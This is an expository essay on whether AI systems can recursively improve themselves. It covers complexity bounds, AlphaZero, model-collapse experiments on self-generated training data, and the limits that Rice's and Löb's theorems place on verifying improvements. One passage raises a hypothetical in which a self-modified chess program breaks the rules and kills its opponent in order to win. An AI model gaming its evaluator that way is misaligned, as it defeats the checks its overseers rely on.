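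Another of Legg's theorems supports Mahoney's conclusion better. Any consistent formal system that can express claims about what programs learn has a complexity limit. For any level above that limit, the system cannot prove that any particular program learns all sequences up to that level. If it could, a short program could search for such a proof and print the predictor it describes. That predictor would have a low K because the short search program produces it, but the main theorem requires its K to be high. Legg estimates that the limit is around 1,000 bits for reasonable formal systems, and infers that work on very general predictors must at some point become "mainly an experimental endeavour".

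This barrier concerns proofs of near-universal ability. It does not rule out proofs of narrower improvements, which are the kind a Gödel machine searches for. Even if RSI has to be experimental, it does not need outside information, because a closed system can test its variants against a built-in evaluator such as the rules of chess.

### More bits without more ability

Legg's theorem implies that a nearly universal predictor needs many bits. Adding bits does not necessarily add ability, though Premise 3 is often taken to include this converse. As Yudkowsky remarks in *Complexity and Intelligence*, a system that takes in random bits raises its K but learns nothing. He makes a similar point about programs that decide whether other programs halt. A program with 500 states could, at the very most, solve this problem for all programs of up to about 500 states, but he would be astonished by one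 that solved it for all programs of up to 50. We can infer little about a typical program of a given size from a limit on what the best program of that size could do.

A better program can be shorter than a worse one. Critics of the complexity argument have illustrated this online with two programs that predict the path of a ball thrown on the Moon. One stores a hundred measured positions and draws straight lines between them. The other stores the starting position, the starting velocity and the strength of lunar gravity, and calculates a parabola. The second is more accurate and has a lower K. The critics also mention a program whose several megabytes of false data make it both more complex and less accurate.

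A more careful version of the argument against RSI starts with the shortest program that predicts the world to a given standard. Any program that predicts better also meets that standard, so it must be at least as long. This is valid, but it applies only to a program with no wasted bits, and programs that people write or that come out of training are very unlikely to meet that condition. A billion-bit system that performs as well as some million-bit program could improve for a long time before its length became the obstacle.

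### Much more ability from few extra bits

Yudkowsky's most extreme example is a program of about 400 bits that simulates a whole universe. Life evolves in it, civilisations spread across its galaxies, and over trillions of years they build minds far beyond human ones. This civilisation as a whole still has a K of at most about 400 bits. A single one of its minds has a far higher K, because a program that prints only that mind must also specify where to find it, which takes an enormous number of bits. He asks whether that "complex" mind would be more powerful than the "simple" civilisation it belongs to.

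The example shows that a low K does not rule out great ability. But the simulation needs more computing power than could exist, so the example does not establish that a real machine could reach such ability. Yudkowsky concedes this when he says that a self-improving mind might be more limited in practice if it ran on a laptop.

AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, is a real example on a smaller scale. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) gave it the rules of a game, a way to represent the board and the moves, a typical number of legal moves and a maximum game length, but no examples of human play.

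1. A neural network with random initial weights reads a board position. It outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of how the game will end.
2. Before each move, the program searches ahead by simulating 800 continuations. It favours moves that the network rates highly and that it has not yet explored much.
3. It picks a move in proportion to how often the search visited it, and plays both sides until the game ends.
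4. The rules score the result as a win, a draw or a loss.
5. Training adjusts the network so that its estimates come closer to the actual results and its move probabilities come closer to those from the search.
6. The adjusted network guides the next games.

The search usually finds better moves than the network alone, so training the network to copy the search improves it, and a better network improves the next search. The rules of the game are the independent evaluator. About 5,000 specialised chips generated the games, and another 64 trained the network.

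| Game | Games played in training | Training time | Overtook an earlier champion after | Final match of 100 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | 4 hours (Stockfish) | 28 wins, 72 draws, 0 losses against Stockfish |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | under 2 hours (Elmo) | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses against Elmo |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | 8 hours (AlphaGo Lee) | 60 wins, 40 losses against AlphaGo Zero |

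Human experts had refined the champion programs Stockfish and Elmo for years, and both already played at a superhuman level. AlphaZero also discovered for itself the 12 chess openings people play most often.

If training is deterministic, anyone with the rules, the training code, the random seed and the number of training steps can regenerate the final weights exactly. The rules, code and seed were there from the start, so only the number of steps was new. That number was 700,000, which takes 20 bits to write down and fewer than 30 with the bits that mark where it ends. By the logarithmic bound, the whole system gained fewer than 30 bits of K, plus a small constant, as it went from random play to beating Stockfish.

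The actual training run was probably not deterministic. With thousands of chips working in parallel, small differences in timing can affect which games reach the network first. Those differences are technically outside information, but they are noise, and there is no reason to think they made the program play better. A deterministic version of the same training should reach about the same strength.

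Many conventional chess programs use a simpler example of the same thing, an endgame table that lists the best move in every position with six or fewer pieces, and in some positions with seven. Other programs calculated these tables in advance from the rules, by working backwards from positions where the game is over. A table fills an enormous file but has a low K, because a short program can generate it. It makes the chess program stronger because the program doesn't have time to repeat the calculation during a game.

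Chess suits a closed system because the rules contain everything relevant to playing well and the score is never wrong. AlphaZero therefore shows that large gains in ability do not always need large gains in K, but it gives no evidence about tasks that depend on facts outside the rules.

### A faster way to multiply matrices

In mathematics, which is much broader than chess, new knowledge can also follow from information a system already has. A recent example is matrix multiplication. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices (square tables of numbers) in the obvious way takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen reduced the number of operations to about n^2.81, and by 2024 further work had lowered the exponent to about 2.371. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, recounts how OpenAI lowered it to 9/4, or 2.25, in October 2026.

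OpenAI proved that such methods exist but did not construct one. Pass (2026) then gave an explicit construction in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*. It multiplies matrices of whole numbers with an exponent as close to 9/4 as desired. The result concerns operation counts for extremely large matrices, and Maier does not expect it to change practical computing.

The method adds almost no algorithmic information to the axioms of mathematics. A short program could list all valid proofs in order of length and stop at the first one that establishes the exponent 9/4. The program's K would be little more than that of the axioms and the statement to prove. But it would be too slow to be useful, because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. Mathematicians had used far better search methods for 55 years without reaching 9/4.

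The machine's own search may have been fairly cheap. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), an unreleased model produced the proof as part of a large collection of results. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that each result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing on average, which they estimate very roughly at $100 to $1,000. The model produced results on 372 of about 4,000 problems. These figures do not show what the matrix result itself cost, and they exclude the computing used to train the model.

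The model also started with knowledge of human mathematics rather than bare axioms, and its proof builds on a theory that Strassen developed. Most of the effort therefore came earlier, in the work of mathematicians and in training. In the terms of premise 3, the starting system already had a high K, which made its search much shorter. But getting from there to the new method required no further observation of the world.

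### Measures that count the work

K cannot measure these gains, because it depends only on the length of the shortest program that produces an answer, however much computation that program needs. Researchers have proposed several measures that take the computation into account.

One is *logical depth*, which the physicist Charles Bennett introduced in the 1980s. An object's logical depth is roughly the running time of the fastest program that produces it, counting only programs close to the minimum length. A million zeros are shallow because a short program prints them quickly. A million coin flips are also shallow, because the shortest program contains the flips and prints them. A deep object has a short description, but producing the object from that description takes a long time. AlphaZero's weights are probably deep, although nobody has proved that no equally short program could generate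 them faster.

Bennett also proved that a fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow object into a much deeper one. So a closed system can gain depth, but only slowly. Depth does not guarantee usefulness, since a program that scrambled a number for a year would probably produce a deep but useless result.

*Accessible information* is the information that a procedure with limited computing time can extract from data. Zenil and colleagues explain it with a search. Suppose one box in a row of 1,024 is marked, and every position is equally likely. The full row determines the mark's position, which is log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits of information. A learner who has time to open only 512 boxes has a 50% chance of finding the mark and gaining all 10 bits. Otherwise, 512 boxes remain, and the learner gains 1 bit from halving the possibilities. The average gain is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 bits.

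In general, after inspecting b of n boxes the learner has on average

log₂ n − ((n − b)/n) × log₂(n − b) bits.

Opening a single box yields about 0.01 bits. Opening 768 yields 8 bits, and opening 1,023 yields all 10, since only one box remains. Only the amount of searching differs between these cases.

For a wider class of problems, Zenil and colleagues define accessible information as the most that any procedure within a given budget can reveal about the unknown. A larger budget may increase this amount, but never beyond the total in the data. So a self-improving program may become much better at using its evidence without violating the data-processing inequality, the rule that processing cannot create information about the outside world. They offer accessible information as a way to distinguish better use of evidence from new information about the world, not as a new universal measure.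 Using it in practice would require knowing the best procedure for each budget, which nobody knows for most real problems.

A third measure tries to separate structure that a learner can use from noise. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, call it *epiplexity*, short for epistemic complexity. They consider all programs that can assign probabilities to some data X within a time limit T, and choose the program P that minimises

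(length of P) + (average number of bits needed to record X with the help of P).

The length of the chosen program is the data's epiplexity, which measures its learnable structure. The second term is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random to an observer with that much time.

Random bits have almost no epiplexity, because no program can find a pattern in them. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 also has very little, because its pattern is so simple. A secure pseudorandom generator might stretch a truly random seed of a few hundred bits into a million bits. The output scores low on older measures, since its ordinary entropy is only that of the seed and its K is also small. But an observer without enough time to break the generator sees almost a million bits of randomness and practically no structure.

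Computation can also produce structure that is worth learning. In the Game of Life, a few fixed rules switch the cells of a grid on and off, and moving shapes called gliders emerge. An observer with unlimited time needs to know only the rules, but one without enough time to simulate every step predicts better if it also learns how gliders behave. Its best model may therefore be longer than the rules. Similarly, Finzi and colleagues think the older measures, by which AlphaZero learned next to nothing, fail to capture what happened in its training.

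They estimate epiplexity from the training of neural networks. As a network learns, its prediction error falls towards a final level, and the total excess above that level approximates how much structure has entered the weights. Their theoretical guarantee is much weaker than these examples might suggest. Assuming certain kinds of encryption are secure, they prove that the epiplexity of some data grows at least logarithmically with the length of the data, which they acknowledge is very modest. They also warn that high epiplexity does not guarantee good performance on any particular task, because the structure may be irrelevant to it.

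### More copies and more speed

If computation can produce ability without many new bits, adding computing power should be one way to improve. McCabe made this point with his billion PCs. Describing a billion identical computers takes only 30 bits more than describing one, to specify the number one billion. Mahoney himself had supplied a small example, the 376-byte computer worm SQL Slammer, whose population doubled every eight seconds and saturated the internet in ten minutes. One copy could never have done that, although the K of all the copies together was hardly higher than that of one.

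How much a billion computers can achieve depends on the task. They can open a billion boxes at once when searching for a marked one, but they are no faster than a single machine at a calculation in which every step needs the result of the one before. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, sees no clear link between how many individuals take part in a decision and how intelligent the outcome is, although he grants that larger societies may produce inventions faster and that an ant colony seems cleverer than an ant. So McCabe's example shows that K is a poor measure of usefulness, but not that a billion copies of a program would be more intelligent than one.

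Hutter also separates speed from intelligence. If an agent and everything around it ran twice as fast, nothing would change from the agent's point of view. If only the agent sped up, it would have more time to think between events, so its decisions should improve, but it would receive less new information for each hour of its own thinking. He asks whether a program that gives exactly the same answers as another, only faster, is more intelligent, and finds no clear boundary between speed and intelligence.

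Capability is defined with a time limit, so greater speed alone can raise it. But speed alone doesn't explain AlphaZero's improvement. It examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, and won because it was much better at choosing which positions to examine.

Both kinds of improvement have limits. Nobody can play noughts and crosses better than the perfect strategy, which is easy to learn. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but no machine can calculate it in practice, so Hutter expects programs to keep getting closer without reaching it. Matrix multiplication also has a limit, according to a proof that OpenAI released in November 2026. Maier reports that the proof puts the exponent at exactly 9/4, so no method can go lower, and that OpenAI has formalised the result in the proof checker Lean.

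Hutter is also sceptical about improvement through better algorithms alone. He finds an intelligence explosion implausible in an imagined society of artificial minds with a fixed amount of computing power. He offers little argument for this judgement, which concerns how far better software can go, not how many bits the society gains.

### Facts that no computation can supply

Premise 3 does hold for one kind of ability, the kind that depends on facts about the world that a system neither has nor can infer. Yudkowsky observes that a closed system with unlimited memory could imagine every possible experience and its own reaction to each. Seeing a brilliant proof written in the sky would then teach it no new mathematics, because it could have imagined the same proof. But it could not tell which of these experiences was really happening. It could list all 1,048,576 possible results of 20 coin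 flips and prepare a plan for each, but it would still lack the 20 bits needed to identify which result occurred. For the same reason, he writes, looking at the stars helps one find out where in the universe one is.

Tasks differ widely in how many such bits they need. Perfect chess needs none beyond the rules. A directory of a million people whose ten-digit telephone numbers were chosen at random needs about 33 million bits, about 33 for each number, and reasoning cannot supply them. Most practical work lies in between. In medicine, a better reasoner might draw many more conclusions than a doctor does from general knowledge of the body, but would still need the patient's test results.

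Other facts are computable in principle but easier to observe. The strength of a new alloy follows from the laws of physics and the arrangement of its atoms, so a system that knew both could calculate it. The calculation might take far longer than making a sample and pulling it until it breaks. For a system with limited time, measuring the strength can be as valuable as learning a fact that no calculation could produce, even if the measurement adds almost nothing to the system's K.

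## What happens when a model learns only from its own output?

A language model can write the text that trains its successor, and the successor can do the same for the next model. If nothing else enters the loop, no model can learn a fact such as a particular patient's test result from it. The loop also lacks anything like the rules of chess, which AlphaZero's training program used to determine which games it had won. Successive models might improve, stay the same or get worse. "Information" here means mutual information, the number of bits that a model carries about the world.

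### Processing cannot add facts about the world

The data-processing inequality sets the upper limit. Let X be an unknown fact, Y some data about it, and Z anything that a program computes from Y, possibly with the help of coin flips that have nothing to do with X. With I(X;Y) for the mutual information between X and Y, the inequality is

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

The proof counts in two ways how many bits Y and Z together carry about X. The total is I(X;Y) plus whatever Z adds once Y is known, which is nothing, because Z is made only from Y and unrelated coin flips. The total is also I(X;Z) plus whatever Y adds once Z is known, which cannot be negative. I(X;Z) is therefore at most I(X;Y).

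Suppose one of eight wells is contaminated and each is equally likely to be the one. Identifying it takes 3 bits of information. A laboratory tests a mixture of water from the first four wells and finds contamination, which gives 1 bit. A model could write a million pages of analysis from this result and train a successor on them, but the successor would still have at most 1 bit about the well and could identify it no more than one time in four.

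In a self-training loop, information passes from the world to the original data, then to the first model, the text it generates, the second model and so on. The amount of information about the world cannot increase at any step. A later model that also trains on the original data may gain information that the first model did not extract from them. A new measurement of the world raises the limit set by the original data.

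Within this limit, accessible information can still grow. Zenil and colleagues tested this with 48 hidden rules, each generating a string of bits. A small neural network trained on the first 16 bits of a string predicted the next 64 with 54% accuracy, little better than guessing. A second method took a prepared list of rules, kept those that fitted the same 16 bits, and averaged their predictions, reaching 75% accuracy. The list supplied prior knowledge that the network lacked, but neither method received any further observations.

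Leonid Levin proved an algorithmic counterpart, which applies to individual objects instead of averages. The information that a string y holds about a string x is roughly how many bits shorter the shortest program for x becomes when it can use y. Running a program on y can increase that information by no more than about the program's length. The chance of gaining k bits from coin flips is about 1 in 2^k, so a gain of 20 bits happens about once in a million attempts.

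Levin's result limits how much information a system can hold about something else. Mahoney's logarithmic bound applies instead to the system's total algorithmic complexity, which would rise if the system stored coin flips.

### Imitation has no direction

The data-processing inequality allows a loop to keep all its information and stand still, which is what perfect imitation would do. Zenil and colleagues consider a successor that trains to match its predecessor's distribution, meaning the probability the predecessor gives to each possible text. The usual training loss is cross-entropy, the average number of bits needed to encode the predecessor's output using the successor's probabilities. For a predecessor Q and a successor R,

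loss = H(Q) + D(Q‖R).

H(Q) is the entropy of the predecessor's output, which the successor cannot change. D(Q‖R), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average number of extra bits needed to encode that output using R's probabilities instead of Q's. It is never negative and is zero only when R and Q are identical, so the best possible successor is an exact copy of its predecessor.

Suppose a weather model generates rain on 70% of its simulated days, for a place where it rains on 80% of real days. A successor trained only on those simulated days has a loss of 0.881 bits per day if it copies the 70%. Its loss is 0.922 if it moves to the correct 80%, and 0.912 if it moves the wrong way, to 60%. The loss rises in both directions, so nothing in the training shows which direction is correct. More computing power would only make the successor match the 70% more exactly.

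### How variety drains away

Real training uses finite samples, so the copy is never exact. In the simplest case, the successor draws N items from its predecessor and adopts their proportions as its own. A model's "variety" is the chance that two random draws from it differ. Two draws from the successor come from the same sampled item with probability 1/N, in which case they match. Otherwise they are equivalent to two independent draws from the predecessor. The expected variety is therefore multiplied by 1 − 1/N in each round.

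With N = 1,000 samples per round, each round removes an average of 0.1% of the remaining variety, leaving about 37% after 1,000 rounds. Rare items disappear much faster. An item with a probability of one in a thousand has a 37% chance of being absent from the first sample, and if it is, no later model can produce it.

When a model learns only from its own output, each item's share of the data changes at random, with no tendency on average to rise or fall. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, show that with a fixed sample size only one item eventually remains, and that each item's chance of being the one that remains equals its original probability. They prove a similar result for a bell curve that is refitted in each generation to samples from the previous one. Its width shrinks to zero, while its average distance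 from the original data grows without limit.

Larger samples slow this loss. With a million items per round, 99.9% of the variety remains after 1,000 rounds. If the sample starts at 1,000 items and doubles every round, the total loss never exceeds about 0.2%. In this model, collapse is inevitable only if the sample size stays fixed or grows too slowly.

### How much outside data is enough?

Zenil and colleagues next let in some outside data. In round t, a share aₜ of the training distribution comes from the true distribution P and the rest from the current model Qₜ. If the successor fits this mixture exactly,

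Qₜ₊₁ = aₜP + (1 − aₜ)Qₜ,

so each round multiplies the remaining error by 1 − aₜ. After n rounds, the fraction of the original error that survives is the product of all these factors.

The outside share aₜ can fall towards zero in more than one way. Suppose first that aₜ = 1/(t+2), counting rounds from t = 0, so the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The fraction that survives n rounds is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × n/(n+1). Each numerator cancels the denominator before it, leaving 1/(n+1), which tends to zero as n grows.

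If aₜ = 1/(t+2)², the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The same kind of cancellation leaves (n+2)/(2(n+1)), which tends to one half.

| Rounds | Error left with shares 1/(t+2) | Error left with shares 1/(t+2)² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 54.5% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 50.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 50.05% |

The weather model's initial error was 10 percentage points. Under the first schedule, with outside shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, …, its figure for rainy days rises from 70% to 79.9% within 100 rounds and keeps approaching 80%. Under the second, with shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, …, it never gets past 75%. Both shares tend to zero, but the results differ because the first schedule's shares add up without bound, whereas the second's never total more than about 0.64. A constant outside share of only 1% also brings the error toward zero, halving it every 69 rounds.

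### From inevitable collapse to a narrower claim

The January 2026 version of the same paper had concluded that self-training must collapse whenever the share of outside data tends to zero. It described recursive self-training as an "implosion" of diversity and knowledge, and called a lasting share of outside data "a permanent necessity". It extended the claim to nearly all training that relies on cross-entropy, and to groups of models that learn from one another, arguing that their shared errors reinforce each other. It exempted only settings such as games, where a formal, executable environment encodes the truth.

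The later version withdraws two of these positions. It no longer requires the outside share to stay above some minimum, because a vanishing share can still add up to unlimited correction, as it does in the first schedule. The January version had suggested that causal or algorithmic training goals would let synthetic data "yield new information". The later one acknowledges that the data-processing inequality applies to these methods too, and that they can only make better use of the evidence. Its remaining thesis is that a model does not improve just by matching its own distribution, and that collapse is one of several possible results.

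The mixture calculation omits one part of the January argument, which is that every round of training adds a new error and a shrinking outside share corrects it more and more weakly. Suppose that these errors shift the model's average by a random amount of the same typical size each time. Under the first schedule, the initial error disappears, but the variance from the new errors grows in proportion to the number of rounds, at about a third of the rate without any outside data. If the training sets also grow in proportion to the number of rounds, the new errors become smaller and the variance stays bounded. A vanishing outside share can therefore be enough, but only when the amount of data grows as well.

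Zenil and colleagues also compared three loops on their 48 hidden rules. Each loop began with eight observed bits of a string and added one bit in each of 14 rounds. In the closed loop, the program's current best rule supplied the new bit. In the second, the program received the true value at a random position, and in the third, it received the true value at the position where its leading candidate rules differed most.

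| Source of each new bit | Accuracy on the next 64 bits | Exact rule found |
|---|---|---|
| The program's own prediction | 53.8% | 2.1% |
| The true bit at a random position | 99.0% | 87.5% |
| The true bit where candidates disagreed most | 100% | 100% |

All three programs agreed perfectly with the evidence they had accepted, so internal consistency was no measure of progress. The gap is unsurprising because singling out one of the 11,250 rules on the list takes up to 13.5 bits. Eight observed bits are too few, while 14 more true bits are usually plenty. The experiment illustrates the value of outside facts, but it does not test what a built-in evaluator could do without them.

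### Experiments that replace the data

Shumailov and colleagues started the field by testing self-training on a real language model. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on a set of Wikipedia articles. For each passage of 64 tokens (words or parts of words), the model then generated the next 64, producing an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next generation of the model on that dataset and used it to generate another. They ran each experiment five times.

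They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered it from 115 to 34. With no real text kept after the first generation, the paper gives the loss of performance as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". If that means a rise from 20 to 28, it is hard to reconcile with the starting figure of 34. If it means a loss of 20 to 28 points, the later models ended at around 54 to 62. Either way, the later models still had far lower perplexity than the model before fine-tuning.

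The text also deteriorated. Given a passage about the builders of medieval churches, the original model continued with church architecture, while the fifth generation wrote about translation into more than 100 languages. Later generations produced less varied text, with more of what the original model had assigned high probability. They also introduced errors that the original model would hardly ever have produced.

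Shumailov and colleagues divide the process into two stages. In early collapse, a model loses rare cases. In late collapse, its output hardly resembles the original data and often varies much less. They attribute collapse mainly to finite sampling, but also to models that cannot represent the true distribution and to imperfect training.

In a second experiment, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the real articles, and performance fell only slightly. These models trained for ten passes through the data instead of five, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the real text. Still, the result suggested that a modest amount of real text could prevent most of the harm.

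### Experiments that add to the data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested that possibility directly in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* They trained small language models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and had each model write a new collection of the same size. In one arm of the experiment, the new stories replaced the old ones, while in the other they were added to all the earlier stories, including the original collection. They trained a new model from scratch in each round. The table shows the models' loss on held-out stories, where lower is better.

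| Model | First round | Fourth round, adding | Fourth round, replacing | Tenth round, replacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| The same GPT-2, less random sampling | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Llama 2, 126 million parameters | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | not run |

Replacing the stories made every model worse, and adding to them made every model slightly better. The models in the second row wrote stories with a setting that favours likely words, which made the stories less varied than the model's own distribution, and replacement then did far more damage. Shumailov and colleagues had also generated text by searching for likely continuations, which may have made the collapse they reported worse than it would have been with plain sampling.

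The advantage of adding new stories to the old ones might come partly from the larger training sets. To check this, Gerstgrasser and colleagues ran a third condition that used only the latest model's stories, but as many as the growing set contained. GPT-2's loss in the fourth round was 2.18, better than with simple replacement but still much worse than in the first round. Keeping the old stories therefore helped beyond making the training set larger.

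The improvement from 1.82 to 1.74 does not violate the data-processing inequality, because every later model also trained on the original collection. Extra training is a likely reason for the gain. Each model passed through its data once, so more data meant more training steps. In a separate test on a smaller dataset, three passes instead of one cut the first model's loss from 2.56 to 1.99. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories, so "real" here means only that the data came from outside the loop.

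A simple mathematical case shows why the arms differ. Suppose each model fits a straight-line relationship, possibly with many input variables, to noisy data that the previous model generated. With σ² for the variance of the noise, d for the number of variables and T for the number of data points per round, the first model's expected error is

E = σ²d / (T − d − 1).

After n rounds, the expected error is

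- n × E if new data replace the old;
- (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) × E if the latest model generates an ever larger replacement set;
- (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × E if new data join the old.

After 100 rounds, these come to 100, 5.2 and 1.6 times the first model's error. The second sum keeps growing, though very slowly, while the third never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. When data accumulate, the batch from round i makes up only 1/i of the training set when it is added. Its noise therefore shifts the fitted line only 1/i as much as it would if the batch replaced the earlier data, and adds 1/i² as much squared error. When each batch does replace the earlier data, the noise from every round shifts the line by its full amount, and later rounds don't remove it.

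After n rounds, the original data make up 1/n of the accumulated data, a share that tends to zero at the same rate as in the first mixture schedule. But each round reuses the same original data instead of drawing a fresh sample, so their noise never averages out. In this linear case, accumulation keeps the damage small, but no later model improves on the first.

Results for other kinds of model were more mixed. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that when data accumulated, a model of molecular shapes held steady over eight rounds, but an image model trained on celebrity faces still got slowly worse, and glasses and accessories became rare in the faces it produced. They also interpret a graph from Alemohammad and colleagues (2023) differently. The graph tracks an image generator that always keeps its real training photographs. Alemohammad and colleagues concluded that the photographs only delay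 the decline, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues see a curve that levels off.

### What later work adds

Research from 2025 and 2026 has left the result for pure replacement standing. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) traces collapse mainly to a progressive loss of information about the real distribution, which is what the data-processing inequality would lead one to expect. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves a minimum rate for bell-curve models. After T rounds of replacement, with d effective dimensions and at least n samples per round, the expected distance from the truth is at least

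1 − exp(−T²d / (128πn)),

on a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap. For a million samples and 100 dimensions, this guarantees a distance of only about 1% after 200 rounds but 63% after 2,000. The damage can stay small for a long time and then build up quickly. The same work finds that keeping even 1% real data changes the picture.

Researchers disagree about whether mixing human and synthetic data prevents collapse. *Position* (2025) argues that when data accumulate, the error will probably stay bounded even as the human share of the internet falls towards zero, though some of the guarantees require that AI text output not grow too fast. It adds that the leading laboratories have already stored large amounts of human text. Dohmatob and colleagues hold that collapse generally persists in mixtures unless the synthetic share vanishes. *Reviewing Model Collapse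 and Countermeasures* (2026), a review, warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse.

Much of the disagreement about model collapse is over what "collapse" means. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the term when the error keeps growing, and they list several other meanings in use, including narrowing to one type of output and the amplification of artefacts. A model whose error settles at 1.6 times its starting value has not collapsed by their definition, but it has if collapse means any lasting loss compared with training on real data alone.

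Experiments also differ in how much old data they keep. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites work in which each model trains on a fixed-size sample of the accumulated data, so later models don't get larger training sets. The error still levels off, though the paper suggests that lasting stability may need fresh real data in every round. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) cites a study of logical expressions in which the share of synthetic data was the main predictor of collapse. That may well hold within one experimental design, but the share is a poor guide for comparing designs, because training on a dataset that is 99% synthetic can be stable if the remaining 1% is the original data and the dataset keeps growing.

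### Two meanings of "closed"

Mahoney required that a recursively self-improving system use only information that was available at the start. By that test, a program that writes proofs and submits them to a built-in proof checker is closed. But it is not "epistemically closed" in the sense of Zenil and colleagues, because the checker's verdicts come from outside the family of models that writes the proofs.

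Neither sense implies the other, as the following cases show.

| System | Closed for Mahoney? | Closed for Zenil and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|
| A model that trains only on its own text, with pseudorandom sampling | Yes | Yes |
| A model that trains only on its own text, with truly random sampling | No | Yes |
| A model that also keeps its original human text, with pseudorandom sampling | Yes | No |
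| A theorem prover with a built-in proof checker | Yes | No |
| A model that takes new measurements | No | No |

The third case matters most for the model-collapse experiments. Human text that a system has had from the beginning adds no new information, yet keeping it in the training set can be enough to prevent collapse. A system can therefore be closed in Mahoney's sense without collapsing.

A proof checker helps more than stored text because it steers training toward correct answers. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, reports that self-training works in areas such as code and mathematics, where answers can be checked, and degrades elsewhere. A theorem prover on a sealed computer still cannot learn new facts about the outside world, such as which well is contaminated, and its algorithmic complexity still grows only logarithmically. Neither limit prevents it from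 proving more theorems in an hour than it could the day before, and the evidence that models collapse when they imitate themselves is no reason to expect this improvement to stop.

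## How can a system tell that a change is an improvement?

A theorem prover on a sealed computer can keep improving because its proof checker never accepts a false proof. Most abilities have no such checker, but a self-improving system must still decide whether to keep each new version of itself. A higher score from its evaluator suggests that the new version is more capable but doesn't guarantee it. In June 2008, Mahoney looked for an evaluator that could keep working after the system was more intelligent than the people who built it.

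### Problems that are hard to solve but easy to check

Other members of the SL4 list had suggested tests such as winning an election or making a blockbuster film. Mahoney objected that voters and filmgoers judge those tests, and asked how humanity could test for an intelligence greater than its own collective intelligence. He proposed problems that are hard to solve but easy to check, such as factoring the product of two random 1,000-digit primes, finding a set of integers that add up to zero, writing a shorter program that prints a particular snapshot of Wikipedia, proving theorems and winning at chess.

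He then criticised his own proposal, starting with the scheme in which a program plays chess against a randomly altered copy of itself and the loser dies. The altered copy might break the rules, for example by killing its opponent after losing its queen. Even if both programs followed the rules, improvement would end once they had solved the game. Checkers reached that point in 2007, when Jonathan Schaeffer's team proved that perfect play leads to a draw. Chess remains unsolved, and AlphaZero surpassed every human player without coming near a full solution, so a game can leave room for improvement well beyond human play.

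Factoring ever larger numbers would avoid a ceiling, but Mahoney objected that "there are no provably hard problems", because people call a problem hard only after many of them have failed to solve it. This is too strong, since Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that the time needed for perfect play in chess on an n-by-n board grows exponentially. But nobody knows a quick way to check that a move in that game is the best one. For problems whose answers can be checked quickly, hardness depends on the unproved conjecture P ≠ NP, as Mahoney said. Even a proof of the conjecture, he added, would not identify the hard cases. For example, it is hard in general to tell whether some of the numbers in a set add up to zero, but trivial for the set 1, 2, 3, …, n, where none can because all the numbers are positive.

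Mahoney concluded that choosing hard problems takes as much intelligence as solving them. His own factoring example suggests otherwise, since anyone can create a hard problem by multiplying two large primes, without being able to factor such numbers. The difficulty is finding a varied supply of problems that teach more than one skill. Mahoney finally suggested that the agents invent checkable problems themselves, and that parent and altered child compete to solve them. He doubted that this would work, because a random change usually makes the child worse and the contest would be too crude to pick out the rare improvements. Language models that write their own exercises now use a similar method, but with training instead of random changes.

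### What proof cannot settle and testing can

A Gödel machine proves that each rewrite is useful instead of relying on crude contests, but a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 rules out a general method for this. Doing better than the current version is a property of what programs compute, not of how their code is written, and some programs have it while others don't. The theorem shows that no program can correctly decide in every case whether a given program has such a property.

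The proof shows that a program that could always recognize an improvement would solve the halting problem. Let Q be a program that does better than the current version, and let M be any program. Let R be a program that first runs M and, if M stops, does exactly what Q does. R is an improvement if M stops, but never answers anything if M runs forever. A program that could always tell whether R is an improvement could therefore tell whether M stops, which no program can do in every case.

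Rice's theorem does not prevent proofs about particular programs, so a system can accept only the changes it proves to be improvements, as a Gödel machine does. But a theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955 limits even this policy. Let T be a consistent set of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. If T proves the statement "if T proves S, then S is true", then T already proves S. T therefore cannot prove the general claim that everything it proves is true, since it would then prove every statement, including false ones.

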